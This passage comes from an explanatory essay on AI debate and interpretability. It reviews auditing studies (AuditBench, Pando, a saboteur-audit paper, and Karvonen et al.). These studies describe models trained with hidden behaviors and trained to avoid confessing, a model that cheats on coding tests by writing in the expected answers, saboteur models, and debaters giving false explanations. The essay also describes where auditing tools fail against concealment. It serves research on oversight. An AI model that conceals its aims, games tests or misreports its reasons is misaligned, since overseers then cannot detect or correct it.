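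In one case, the agent worked much as Hubinger imagines a debater would. It used an interpretability tool to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess with further tests.

AuditBench measures more directly how much such tools add to plain questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. With questioning alone, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time.

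The table shows how five white-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, affected the success rate on average. All the models were trained not to confess. Some learned only by imitating answers that revealed nothing, while others also learned from examples of confessions to avoid.

| How the model learned its behavior | How it learned not to confess | Change from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
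| Documents describing the behavior | Imitation only | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Imitation only | +0.9 points |
| Documents describing the behavior | Confessions to avoid as well | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Confessions to avoid as well | −3.8 points |

The tools improved audits of the models that were easiest to audit, but made audits worse for models that had learned to conceal more thoroughly. This is discouraging for debate, because debaters that lose whenever an opponent exposes them would also learn to conceal.

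Tools that generated varied prompts helped the investigator more than tools that inspected the target model's internals. The best tool had another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, and it raised the overall success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. On one of the easiest models to audit, which was skeptical of AI regulation, they raised the investigator's successes from 1 of 16 attempts to 8, but two of the tools that generated varied prompts each raised them to 15.

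The investigator did not always understand the evidence it had. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A debater could make the same mistake, in which case the judge would never hear about the evidence.

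One tool changed a model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then often confessed to faults it did not have. The investigator's overall success rate fell to 22.3%. In a debate, Bob could win with such a false confession even if Alice had told the truth.

Auditing can work well when a model does not hide its aims. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, so this result is weak evidence about whether auditing would catch a debater that has learned to deceive.

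### Topics mistaken for reasons

Inspection should be most useful when a model's own explanations are false. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* with 720 small models that made yes-or-no decisions using one to four of ten listed facts. They trained some to explain their decisions honestly, some to give false explanations, and some to give none. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

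| Extra evidence | Honest explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Estimated effect of each fact (RelP) | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

The model's explanation was the best evidence when it was honest, but made predictions worse when it was false. RelP, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact affected a decision, helped in every case, though only by about four points when explanations were false. The sparse autoencoder gave no reliable improvement. These results support giving debaters both cross-examination and inspection.

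Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what inspection can add. Its gain in accuracy can be no more than

√(I/2),

where I measures how much the tool reveals about the model's next decision beyond what the examples and explanation already reveal. If questioning has already revealed everything relevant, I is zero and inspection can't help.

They also found a reason most tools failed. The logit lens, for example, translates a network's intermediate activations into words. About 47% of the variation in its scores depended on which fact it was scoring, and only about 2% on whether the model used that fact in its decision. For RelP, the figures were about 3% and 56%. A tool can therefore show that a model represents something without showing that the representation affects the answer. Alice accused Bob of confusing the two when she said feature 4127 marked only the topic of fraud.

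*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in behavior that nobody had implanted. In one example, a Gemma model was asked about a function that produces random numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameter names had caused the mistake. When the researchers renamed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made it in only 1 of 30 attempts.

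Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behavior. Claude read the conversation and could also use one of three tools for reading activations, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. When a change did affect the behavior, the output of one tool, which describes activations in words, explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6% of cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls it an open challenge to get exceptional gains for AI investigators from such tools.

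Activation readings may still be useful for catching deception despite this result. Most of the behaviors were simple mistakes or odd choices, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behavior may be easier to read with these tools. They also note that developers often take readings after a model has acted, when a representation of past deception may look very different from an intention to deceive. Until better evidence exists, they recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations.

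A debater could run such tests on a saved copy of the opponent. In the bank example, Bob could change who owns the account and ask the copy 30 times whether the code is safe. If the copy said yes just as often when the account belonged to a stranger, the judge would know that Alice's stated reason was not her real one, without knowing what feature 4127 means.
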